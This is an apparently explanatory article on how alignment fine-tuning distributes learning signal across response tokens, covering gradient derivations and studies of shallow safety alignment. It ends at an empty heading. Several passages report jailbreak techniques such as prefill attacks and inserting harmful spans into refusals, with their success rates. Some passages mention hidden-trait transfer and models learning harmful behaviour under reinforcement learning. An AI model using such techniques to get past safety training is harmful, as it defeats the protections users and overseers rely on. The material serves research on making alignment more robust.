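# Which tokens carry the learning signal in alignment fine-tuning

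## Tokens, losses and five ways to measure a learning signal

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers use example responses to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

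In one such example, a user asks how to break into a house, and the target response is a refusal of about forty tokens. It opens with "I cannot fulfill your request", gives a reason, and offers advice on home security instead. After training on enough examples like this, the model refuses such requests. Training used all forty tokens, but which of them made the model learn to refuse?

Most people would guess that the opening words of a refusal taught the model the most, since the rest of a response that begins "I cannot" is fairly ordinary English that the model could mostly predict already. They may well be right, but "taught" could refer to at least five different measurements, and a token can score high on one and low on another.

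### One formula for three kinds of training

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the response so far, $y_{<t}$, it gives a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to every token that could come next, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum over positions:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

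Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises a loss, which is the negative of this sum, so each of the forty tokens has its own loss term. For each term, the model gets the dataset's earlier tokens as context, even if it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, and a training step goes the other way. Since the loss is a sum, the gradient is one too. Every token asks for its own change to the parameters, and the model gets the total:

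$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_t w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w_t$ is a weight, and the sum runs over all response tokens in the batch. Real optimizers start from this sum and rescale it. A positive weight pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The formula goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. The formula also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and only the weight and the origin of the text differ.

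| Training method | Who wrote the response | Weight on each of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | the dataset | $1$ |
| DPO | the dataset, usually | $+\beta\sigma(-s)$ if preferred, $-\beta\sigma(-s)$ if rejected |
| RLVR with GRPO | the model itself | reward minus the average reward of the group |

In the DPO row, $s$ measures how far the model has already come to favour the preferred response, compared with a frozen copy from before the training:

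$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so $s = 0$ and, with $\beta = 0.1$, every preferred token has weight 0.05 and every rejected token has weight −0.05. As the model learns the preference, $s$ grows and the weights shrink towards zero. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) writes out this per-token form. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) interpret it as weighted SFT on the preferred response plus reinforcement learning with a negative reward on the rejected one.

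In GRPO, suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the group average is 0.25. Every token of a correct answer gets a weight of +0.75, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

So in their plain forms, none of these methods treats "cannot" differently from "your". *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that GRPO "assigns identical credit to every token in a sequence". The exceptions are small corrections. GRPO usually clips, which means that it drops the push on a token whose probability has already moved too far since the model wrote the answer. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats such clipping as a mask that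 multiplies the weight. Some versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and that penalty varies by token. If the forty tokens contribute unequally, most of the inequality has to come from the gradients.

Researchers can impose unequal weights. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for doing so by the weights they allow: zero or one, any positive number, or negative numbers as well. Weights of zero or one form a loss mask, which removes a masked token's own loss term but leaves the token in the text, where later tokens can still depend on it.

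Despite the shared formula, RLVR trains on tokens the model sampled, while SFT trains on dataset tokens, which can include ones the model would almost never have generated. The SFT gradient can be rewritten exactly as a reinforcement learning gradient, but *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that this does not change where the text comes from.

### Measurements at a single position

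Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is before anyone looks at the actual token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. Surprisal is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so it depends on the token that did come; in SFT it is the same number as that token's loss. People often use the two loosely for "uncertainty", and they can be far apart. Suppose that before safety training the model gives 99% to "Sure" as the first token of its answer and 1% to "I". The entropy is tiny, about 0.06 (in natural-log units). The refusal in the training data begins with "I", and the surprisal of that token is 4.6. The model was certain and, by the lights of the data, wrong. Had it split its prediction evenly between the two words, entropy and surprisal would both have been 0.69.

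When the model samples from its own predictions, as it does in RLVR, the average surprisal at a position equals the entropy. In SFT the tokens come from a dataset, so the two can differ. A claim that learning happens "where the model is uncertain" can therefore be true of one kind of training and false of the other. High-entropy positions can also contain tokens with little useful content. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the example of the filler "umm", which appears where many words would do and teaches the model very little.

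The token gradient norm is the length of the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, or how large a parameter change the token asks for. It tends to be larger for surprising tokens, because of how the softmax function turns the model's scores into probabilities. KL divergence compares two models, $p$ and $q$, on the same preceding text:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

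It is zero when the two predictions agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

### Positions share their weights

All positions run through the same parameters. There is no separate set of weights for the first token of a refusal, so a change that one token asks for also alters predictions elsewhere. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-probability of a token $y_m$, in any response to any prompt, by

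$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_m) \approx \eta \sum_l w_l \,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_m),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \big\rangle$$

where $l$ runs over the training tokens and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way. Training on "cannot" helps "unable" at another position, in another response, to the extent that their gradients agree. Where they conflict, it hurts.

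*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a fuller version for whole predictions and shows the spillover in practice. Ren fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred responses and tracked the probability of text outside the training pairs. Rephrasings of a trained response became more likely at first and less likely later. The answer to one training question kept becoming more likely as a reply to a different training question, although no example paired the two.

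Sharing also makes positions partly interchangeable. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, ran the whole sequence through the model but computed gradients through only a subset of positions, 100 to 500 of them in models that read left to right. In nearly all their settings, which included mathematics and questions about images, this matched or beat training through every position. I would not assume the result holds for refusals, because none of the tasks was about alignment and the supporting theory assumes that every position is trained towards the same target, which is not the case in next-token prediction. The result still suggests caution about any finding that a chosen subset of tokens is enough, since other subsets might have been enough too.

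### Five meanings of "carrying the signal"

In the simplest sense, a token carries the learning signal if its gradient is large. The gradient's size measures how strongly the token affects the parameters at one moment of training, but not in which direction. A misspelt street name in the refusal may also have a large gradient, in a direction unrelated to refusing. Gradients also add up across examples, so a modest gradient that points the same way in thousands of refusals can outweigh a large one that occurs once. Liu and colleagues add that a token is both the label at its own position and context for every token after it, so its local gradient understates its influence.

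A token may instead matter because the model's prediction at its position changes. To measure this, researchers run the model from before and after training over the same text and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at each position. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) does this for Llama-2 and Gemma models and finds the largest changes at the first few response positions, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment. This comparison shows where predictions changed but cannot identify which training tokens caused the change, because the loss on token thirty may have shifted the prediction at token one. The results also depend on the text used, which in this study was harmful answers that the aligned models would rarely begin to write.

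A different test swaps tokens while the model is generating and requires no training. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through one GPT-3.5 response token by token, substituted each alternative to which the model gave a reasonably high probability, and had the model complete the text many times. A position is a forking token if the final answers shift sharply there. In one question about an actress, the correct answer remained the most likely until token 34, where the distribution became concentrated on a wrong name. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks.

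The swap test shows that a token steers the outcome, but this isn't evidence about learning. Qi and colleagues gave harmful requests to the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, and it produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% when they forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Those words steer what follows even in a model that hasn't been taught to refuse. This suggests that safety training may need to add little more than a habit of starting that way, but the swap test alone can't identify which training tokens instil the habit.

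That requires intervening on the training. In a removal test, the researcher masks the loss on some tokens, trains a fresh model, and checks whether the behaviour still appears. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) applied this test to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, here bad medical advice. When a small Llama model was trained on all tokens, 8.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Masking the 40% of tokens they had scored as most important reduced this to 0.4%, while masking a random 40% left it at 8.0%. Of the five methods, this one gives the most direct evidence, though the comparison is not quite fair because the targeted mask removed more of the total loss than the random mask did, for the same number of tokens. The test also measures the effect of the masked tokens as a group, so it gives little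 information about any single token.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because other tokens may carry the same signal. In one experiment, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) trained a student model on text from a teacher with a hidden trait, masking the first token in each response where the teacher's choice differed from the student's. With 60,000 examples, the measure of the transferred trait fell only from 8.5 to 7.1, so the masked tokens contributed something, but most of the transfer survived without them. A complementary test is to train on the suspect tokens alone. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues ran both tests on divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different hidden biases would choose different next tokens, and found that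 training on these alone preserved the transfer, while masking them weakened it.

Retraining is expensive, which is the appeal of an attribution score that links each token to the final update. Masud and Parvez compute theirs from the model before training, $\theta_0$, and the total parameter change, $\Delta\theta$:

$$s_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

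For a small update, this is close to the inner product of the token's gradient with $\Delta\theta$. A high score means that the update made the token more likely, but not that the token caused the update. $\Delta\theta$ sums the contributions of all the tokens, and the others might have raised this one's probability without its help. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and therefore follow the scores with a removal test. Their scores also correlate with surprisal in the original model (0.68), so a token's high score may partly reflect that its probability had more room to rise.

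Liu and colleagues score each token by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a loss on held-out examples of the target task, and adding an estimate of the token's effect on later positions. Unlike the gradient norm and the total update, this score is tied to a chosen behaviour, but it misses any aspects of that behaviour that the held-out examples don't cover.

In the forty-token refusal, the first token, "I", could easily pass most of these tests. The model gave "Sure" a higher probability, so the surprisal of "I" is high and its gradient is probably large; training changes the prediction there; and putting "Sure" back at generation time may turn the refusal into an answer. Masking the loss on "I" could still make little difference if training on "cannot" and the reasons after it changes the shared weights in the same way. A word in the middle of those reasons, such as "illegal", might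 have an unremarkable gradient and no effect when swapped, yet contribute to the refusal habit through thousands of similar examples. Detecting that contribution would require a training run that masks the word's loss, and probably also the loss on other words that have the same effect.

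## What the gradient equations predict

We can partly work out from the training equations alone which tokens carry the learning signal. At the model's output, the size of a token's gradient depends only on the probabilities the model predicted and on which token came next. Two papers from 2026 argue, for different reasons, that safety training has to concentrate on the first few positions of a response. Real models only partly meet the assumptions behind each argument.

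### The gradient of one token's loss

For every token $v$ in its vocabulary, a model computes a score $z_v$, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the next token in the training data is $y$, its loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

and differentiating with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial (-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

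where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. The gradient is the list of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a single 1 at the target. A training step raises the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The length of this gradient, as *ProFit* (2026) writes it, is

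$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert = \sqrt{(1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2}$$

with $e_y$ for the one-hot list. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

| Model's prediction | Token in the data | Entropy | Surprisal | Gradient length | Average length if the model samples the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% refuse, 1% comply, 1% other | comply | 0.11 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| four options at 25% each | any of them | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
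| 99% one token, 1% another | the expected one | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the model gives the refusing token a 98% probability, but the training data contains a compliant answer, as at the start of a harmful fine-tune. The gradient has entries of 0.98 for the refusing token, −0.99 for the compliant one and 0.01 for the third option, so its length is close to the maximum. In the second row, the model gives four tokens equal probability, and the gradient is shorter. The largest gradient falls on a low-entropy position, so selecting only high-entropy tokens will miss it.

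*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues the opposite, that high-entropy tokens dominate the SFT gradient. Its derivation compares them with low-entropy positions where the model already gives high probability to the right token, as in the third row. It leaves out low-entropy positions where the model gives high probability to a wrong token. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these "confident conflicts" and found a prominent cluster of them in SFT data, but not in text that the models had generated.

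Diao and colleagues blame these tokens for most of the damage that SFT does to a model's general abilities, so they multiply each token's loss by its entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the first row, the multiplier would be about 0.04. A multiplier that small would help protect a safety-trained model from a harmful fine-tune, but it would also nearly eliminate the learning signal from the first word of a refusal when a base model confidently predicts compliance. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* recommends roughly the reverse, keeping a strong emphasis on low-entropy positions where the model is wrong and reducing the weight of high-entropy tokens that other words could replace. The choice depends on whether the developer wants to keep the model's confident prediction.

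Entropy is a better guide when the model samples its own tokens, as in RLVR. A model that gives refusal a 98% probability rarely samples anything else, so the large gradient rarely occurs. The average squared gradient length at a position is $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The last column of the table gives the average lengths, which put the three positions in the same order as entropy does. GRPO multiplies this gradient by a reward-based weight. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same factor of $1 - p$ for the sampled token.

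The absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to exactly $2(1 - p_y)$. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this to show that a few surprising tokens can dominate a response's summed gradient. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied a similar formula to 1.18 million tokens that a student model had written while learning from a teacher, and found that tokens with a low probability under the student accounted for a larger share of the total. This is partly because the formula contains $1 - p$, but the student's largest disagreements with its teacher were also on those tokens.

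These are the lengths of gradients with respect to the logits. The chain rule gives the parameter gradient by multiplying the logit gradient by a matrix of derivatives that differs between positions. In a final layer with its own weights, the parameter gradient's length is the logit gradient's length times the length of the hidden vector entering that layer. Earlier layers have no such simple relation, so a token with a logit gradient twice as long as another's may not change the parameters twice as much.

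### Young's argument

A large gradient may have nothing to do with harm. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out which positions can change the average harm of a model's responses. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a score learned from human judgements takes the place of RLVR's automatic check. Young represents that score by a function $\text{Harm}(y)$, between 0 and 1 for a complete response, and assumes that training minimises

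$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average harm of responses the model itself samples, the second term keeps the model near the base model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A two-token example is enough to follow the argument. Suppose that half of a model's responses to some harmful request start to comply, and that one in five of those recovers at the second token and refuses after all. Responses that start with a refusal stay harmless. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens:

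$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

Before the first token, $h_0 = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the first token begins a refusal, $h_1 = 0$, and if it begins a compliant answer, $h_1 = 0.8$. The average of the two is still 0.4. $h_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, because a forecaster can't expect in advance to revise their own forecast in a particular direction.

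Young calls the average squared jump in $h_t$ the harm information at position $t$:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

The first token moves the forecast by 0.4 either way, so $I_1 = 0.16$. After a refusal, the second token doesn't change the forecast. After a compliant start, it moves the forecast from 0.8 to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2, a variance of 0.16. Half the responses start this way, so $I_2 = 0.08$. The two add up to 0.24, the total variance of harm across responses, and Young proves that this equality always holds.

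The next step is the gradient. A standard identity says that the gradient of the expected harm is the average of $\text{Harm}(y)$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$. Young splits the harm into its jumps and the log-probability into its tokens, and then multiplies out. A jump from before position $t$ is already a fixed number when the model chooses token $t$, and the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the model's own choices, so those products vanish. A jump from after position $t$ has an average of zero whatever token $t$ was, so they vanish too. Only the products from the same position survive:

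$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures how much the choice of token and the resulting harm vary together. In the example, if one parameter sets the log-odds of recovering after a compliant start, the covariance after that start is −0.16. Averaging over both starts gives −0.08, so a small increase in the parameter reduces expected harm by 0.08 times the increase. The corresponding figure for the log-odds of refusing at the first token is −0.2.

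Suppose the first $k$ tokens determine whether a response is harmful. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. At each position after the horizon, $h_t$ no longer depends on the token the model picks, so the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Young concludes that "standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment", however well the optimizer works, and offers this as the explanation for the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured.

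The theorem is about averages over many samples. GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, so any single update still changes the probabilities of late tokens. Beyond the horizon, these changes are noise that cancels on average, though some of it remains in a finite batch.

If harm is still open but only 1% of responses start by complying, $I_2$ falls from 0.08 to 0.0016, and the gradient for recovery shrinks by the same factor of 50. ($I_1$ falls too, to 0.0063.) The second token matters as much as before after a compliant start, but such starts are rare, and successful safety training makes them rarer. Young's general bound, under which a position's gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, falls only about sevenfold.

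Unlike in the case of a settled outcome, the objective here favours deep alignment, and the obstacle is slow learning. The exact minimum of Young's objective is $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$, which multiplies the base model's odds of recovery after a compliant start by $e^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, the recovery rate rises from 20% to 97%, whether compliant starts make up half of the responses or one in a thousand, because the harm avoided and the KL penalty both shrink in proportion to how often those starts occur. Young also proves that for small $\lambda$ the KL divergence at each position is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. But this divergence is averaged over the model's own text, so even a large change after a rare opening would barely affect it.

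Young's remedy is to add a recovery penalty:

$$\mu \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \, \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q}\big[1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \in R \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

$R$ is a set of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $Q$ is a collection of harmful openings. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ can reduce it with depth. Since the openings come from $Q$, the model trains on them even if it would never write them. Beyond the horizon, the best solution adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. If the base model would recover with probability 1%, adding 5 raises that to 60%. If the base probability is one in a million, reaching even odds takes an addition of 13.8, which requires the model to move a long way from its base. The penalty gives a theoretical reason for training on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer.

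### Refusal tokens the base model can already predict

SFT and DPO usually learn from a dataset, so an argument about the model's own samples does not cover their gradients. Young counts DPO among the methods the analysis covers. In theory DPO shares its optimum with RLHF, but their gradients differ. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected harmful answer, including those that come long after the harm is determined.

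Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) address SFT and DPO directly in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from the idea that a base model that has read "I cannot fulfill your request" can predict much of what follows. They call this autoregressive consistency and define it to mean that, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token of the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

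The rest follows from the softmax. The matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits is $A = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and if one token has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the squared size of $A$ is below $2\epsilon$. If $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can move the logits, each late token's gradient satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

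For SFT, the late part of the loss gradient is a sum of such terms. For DPO, it is a weighted difference between two of these sums, one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer, so it is also small. Lyu and colleagues show by induction that late tokens stay predictable after each training step, so their gradients stay small in the next step.

Unlike Young's main theorems, this argument also covers changes in late predictions caused by the loss on early tokens, because the bound on $A$ limits how far a late prediction can move, whatever the cause.

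However, the bound is useful only when $\epsilon$ is small, and the measured values are not. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as a "soft" version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound becomes $2C$, which adds no restriction because logit gradients are never longer than 1.41.

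The sum of the gradient's absolute values is $2(1 - p_y)$, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average gradient of 1.0 per token, half the maximum. In the forty-token refusal, the first three tokens can contribute at most 6 in total, while the other 37 would contribute about 37 at that average. Most of the total gradient would therefore come from later positions, even though each opening token still has a larger gradient.

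The conclusion may still hold because of the direction of the gradients. If the base model gives similar probabilities to "illegal" and "unethical", the loss on that token mostly teaches it which word is preferred in this dataset, and the preference may be reversed in another refusal. The push from "Sure" to "I" is the same in thousands of examples. This explanation seems likely, but it depends on gradients agreeing across examples, which the bound on their size does not establish.

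The theorem also requires the total movement of the parameters to stay under a cap, which gets tighter as late tokens become less predictable. The theorem therefore may not apply to a long fine-tune that moves the model far from its base, even if its late tokens start out quite predictable.

Both analyses support using recovery examples, for different reasons. After the start of a harmful answer, a consistent model gives "I'm sorry" a very low probability, so the token's gradient is near its maximum, as in the first row of the table. The analyses differ on late words that are hard to predict but don't affect harm, which can have a large gradient in SFT but have an average gradient of zero in Young's formula.

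### The incomplete-learning account

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers an earlier explanation based on token order. It argues that training on sequences weakens the learning signal at later positions, whatever the method, so safety training starts to change the model's later predictions but doesn't finish. According to the paper, early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency. It adds that they also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them collect gradients from many loss terms.

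The first reason does not fit the equations well. The logit gradient contains the predicted probabilities but no term for position. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes each position through the same number of layers, and its attention mechanism gives each position direct access to earlier tokens instead of passing information through a long chain of steps. Late gradients may well be smaller, but a derivation would have to rely on something other than position, such as how predictable the tokens are. The second reason is partly right, since the loss on token thirty sends gradients back through the computations at token one. Those gradients change how the model uses token one to predict token thirty. They affect the prediction of token one itself indirectly, through the shared weights.

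Bach and colleagues define the token gradient norm at each position, but their evidence is about the models' predictions. They count "base-favoured" tokens, the vocabulary entries to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests with an adversarial opening, there were 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 on. On ordinary instructions, there were 30 and 25. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of the same work, the most frequent base-favoured tokens were an end-of-text marker, an opening bracket and line breaks.

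These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Token probabilities add up to one, so when training raises some it must lower others, and the lowered tokens are base-favoured by definition. If training had not changed late positions at all, the count there would be zero. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to contention between the two models and the lower late count to a weak gradient, but a rising count would have fit their account equally well. They also compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which belongs to the previous release, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

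Their decoding test is more informative. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates whatever alignment training changed. They tested it against a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer, using a prefill of four tokens. The attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by less than two points. The method would have had no effect if the two models had made identical predictions after those four tokens, so training had apparently shifted the later predictions towards refusal, but by too little to change the outcome. However, four tokens is a short prefill, and an intervention this strong might also stop some harmful answers by making them incoherent.

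### Whether shallow alignment has to follow

An exact harm horizon is an idealisation, because softmax gives every token some probability and a response can always switch between harmful and harmless. In refusals, though, the first few words largely determine which it will be. Qi and colleagues forced a base model to open its answers with a refusal, and some answers still turned harmful. Based on how often that happened, the variance in harmfulness left for later tokens to determine was 0.14 after "I cannot" and only 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot".

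The outcome looks even more fixed once a model has started to comply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B-IT the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

These results describe only text the model writes itself, so a response that starts as a refusal may not stay one if an attacker inserts other text. Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random point, inserted a short harmful span and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT continued without returning to a refusal more than 75% of the time. The test counts any continuation without a stock refusal phrase in its first 50 tokens as a successful attack, so the true rate of harmful answers may be lower.

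The same limit applies to what the model can learn from its own samples. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two base models with 7 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour under GRPO in an environment where it could earn reward, while some chat models of the same size showed little or none. The paper suggests that safety training had made the behaviour too rare to sample, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. By the same logic, a model that never starts a harmful answer can't learn from its own samples to abandon one.

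Shared weights are the more serious problem for Young's conclusion. The theorem about KL divergence at each position assumes that every position has its own parameters. Young drops this assumption in an appendix and finds that updates from early positions can then change late predictions, even though late positions contribute no gradient of their own. Young calls these changes incidental and proves that they have zero covariance with expected harm. But the proof applies to every possible change beyond the horizon, including one that makes the model recover every time, because the harm score is fixed by assumption after that point and no change there can improve it.

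In the two-token example, training on the first token alone can produce deep alignment if the two positions share a parameter. Suppose that this parameter adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing at the first token and to the log-odds of recovering at the second. If we delete the second token's gradient and train on the first until the model refuses 99% of the time, the odds of refusing rise from 1 to 99. The odds of recovery grow by the same factor, which raises the recovery rate from 20% to 96%. With separate parameters, the recovery rate would stay at 20%.

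Real models lie somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues inserted the header that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. This brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even 500 tokens in. In several open model families, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the inserted header could also tell harmful from benign conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Some of that ability may come from pretraining. However, the recovered refusals suggest that the habit learned at the first response position is still available much later if the nearby text resembles the start of a response. It mostly stays inactive in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

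When weights are shared, the theorem does not show that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. It identifies where the average gradient comes from, which Young acknowledges is not the same as where behaviour changes. How far a refusal learned at the first token carries over to later positions depends on how well its gradient agrees with the gradient for recovery there, which has to be measured. Young predicts that aligned models will differ from their base at late positions without being any more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Bach and colleagues' decoding test is some evidence against this prediction. A proper check would measure, at many positions, the KL divergence between a base model and the aligned model trained from it, and the probability of recovery in each.

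## Comparing aligned models with their base models

Researchers can measure how far alignment training moved a model's predictions, without repeating the training, by running the base model and its aligned version over the same text and comparing their predictions at each position. The responses in that text are generated before the comparison. Some studies use the aligned model's own answers, others use harmful answers from a third model, and the results depend on that choice.

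### Most tokens keep their rank

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token. They checked how the Llama-2-7B base model ranked each of these tokens after the same preceding text. A position is unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of them aligned with SFT alone, 5–7% of positions were shifted.

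The shifted tokens mostly concern style and safety. The style tokens include greetings such as "Hello" and "Thank", words such as "Here" that start a list, and the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. The safety tokens include "cannot", "sorry", "apolog" and "Instead". Facts mostly appear at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's top-ranked tokens matched the aligned model's for "Chihuahua" and for the animal's weight and length.

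Lin and colleagues conclude that the two models behave almost identically at most positions, but this holds only while the base model is given the aligned model's text as context. The models' top-ranked tokens differ at 22.3% of positions, so a base model generating text by itself would depart from the aligned model's text by about the fifth token, and probably sooner, because the differences cluster near the start. After that, it may repeat the question or generate new ones.

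The gap also narrowed as the response went on. The KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token came close to 1 near the end. This is partly because the base model is given the earlier tokens of the response. By the hundredth token, its context contains ninety-nine tokens in an assistant's style, and it can continue that style without any training in it.

Rank is also a coarse measure. If training raises the probability of the base model's most likely token from 40% to 95%, the position counts as unshifted, although the KL divergence is about 0.70. Suppose instead that twenty tokens have about 5% each and training raises one of them to 10%. If that token was outside the base model's top three, the position counts as shifted, although the KL divergence is only 0.02.

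### Where the base model is uncertain

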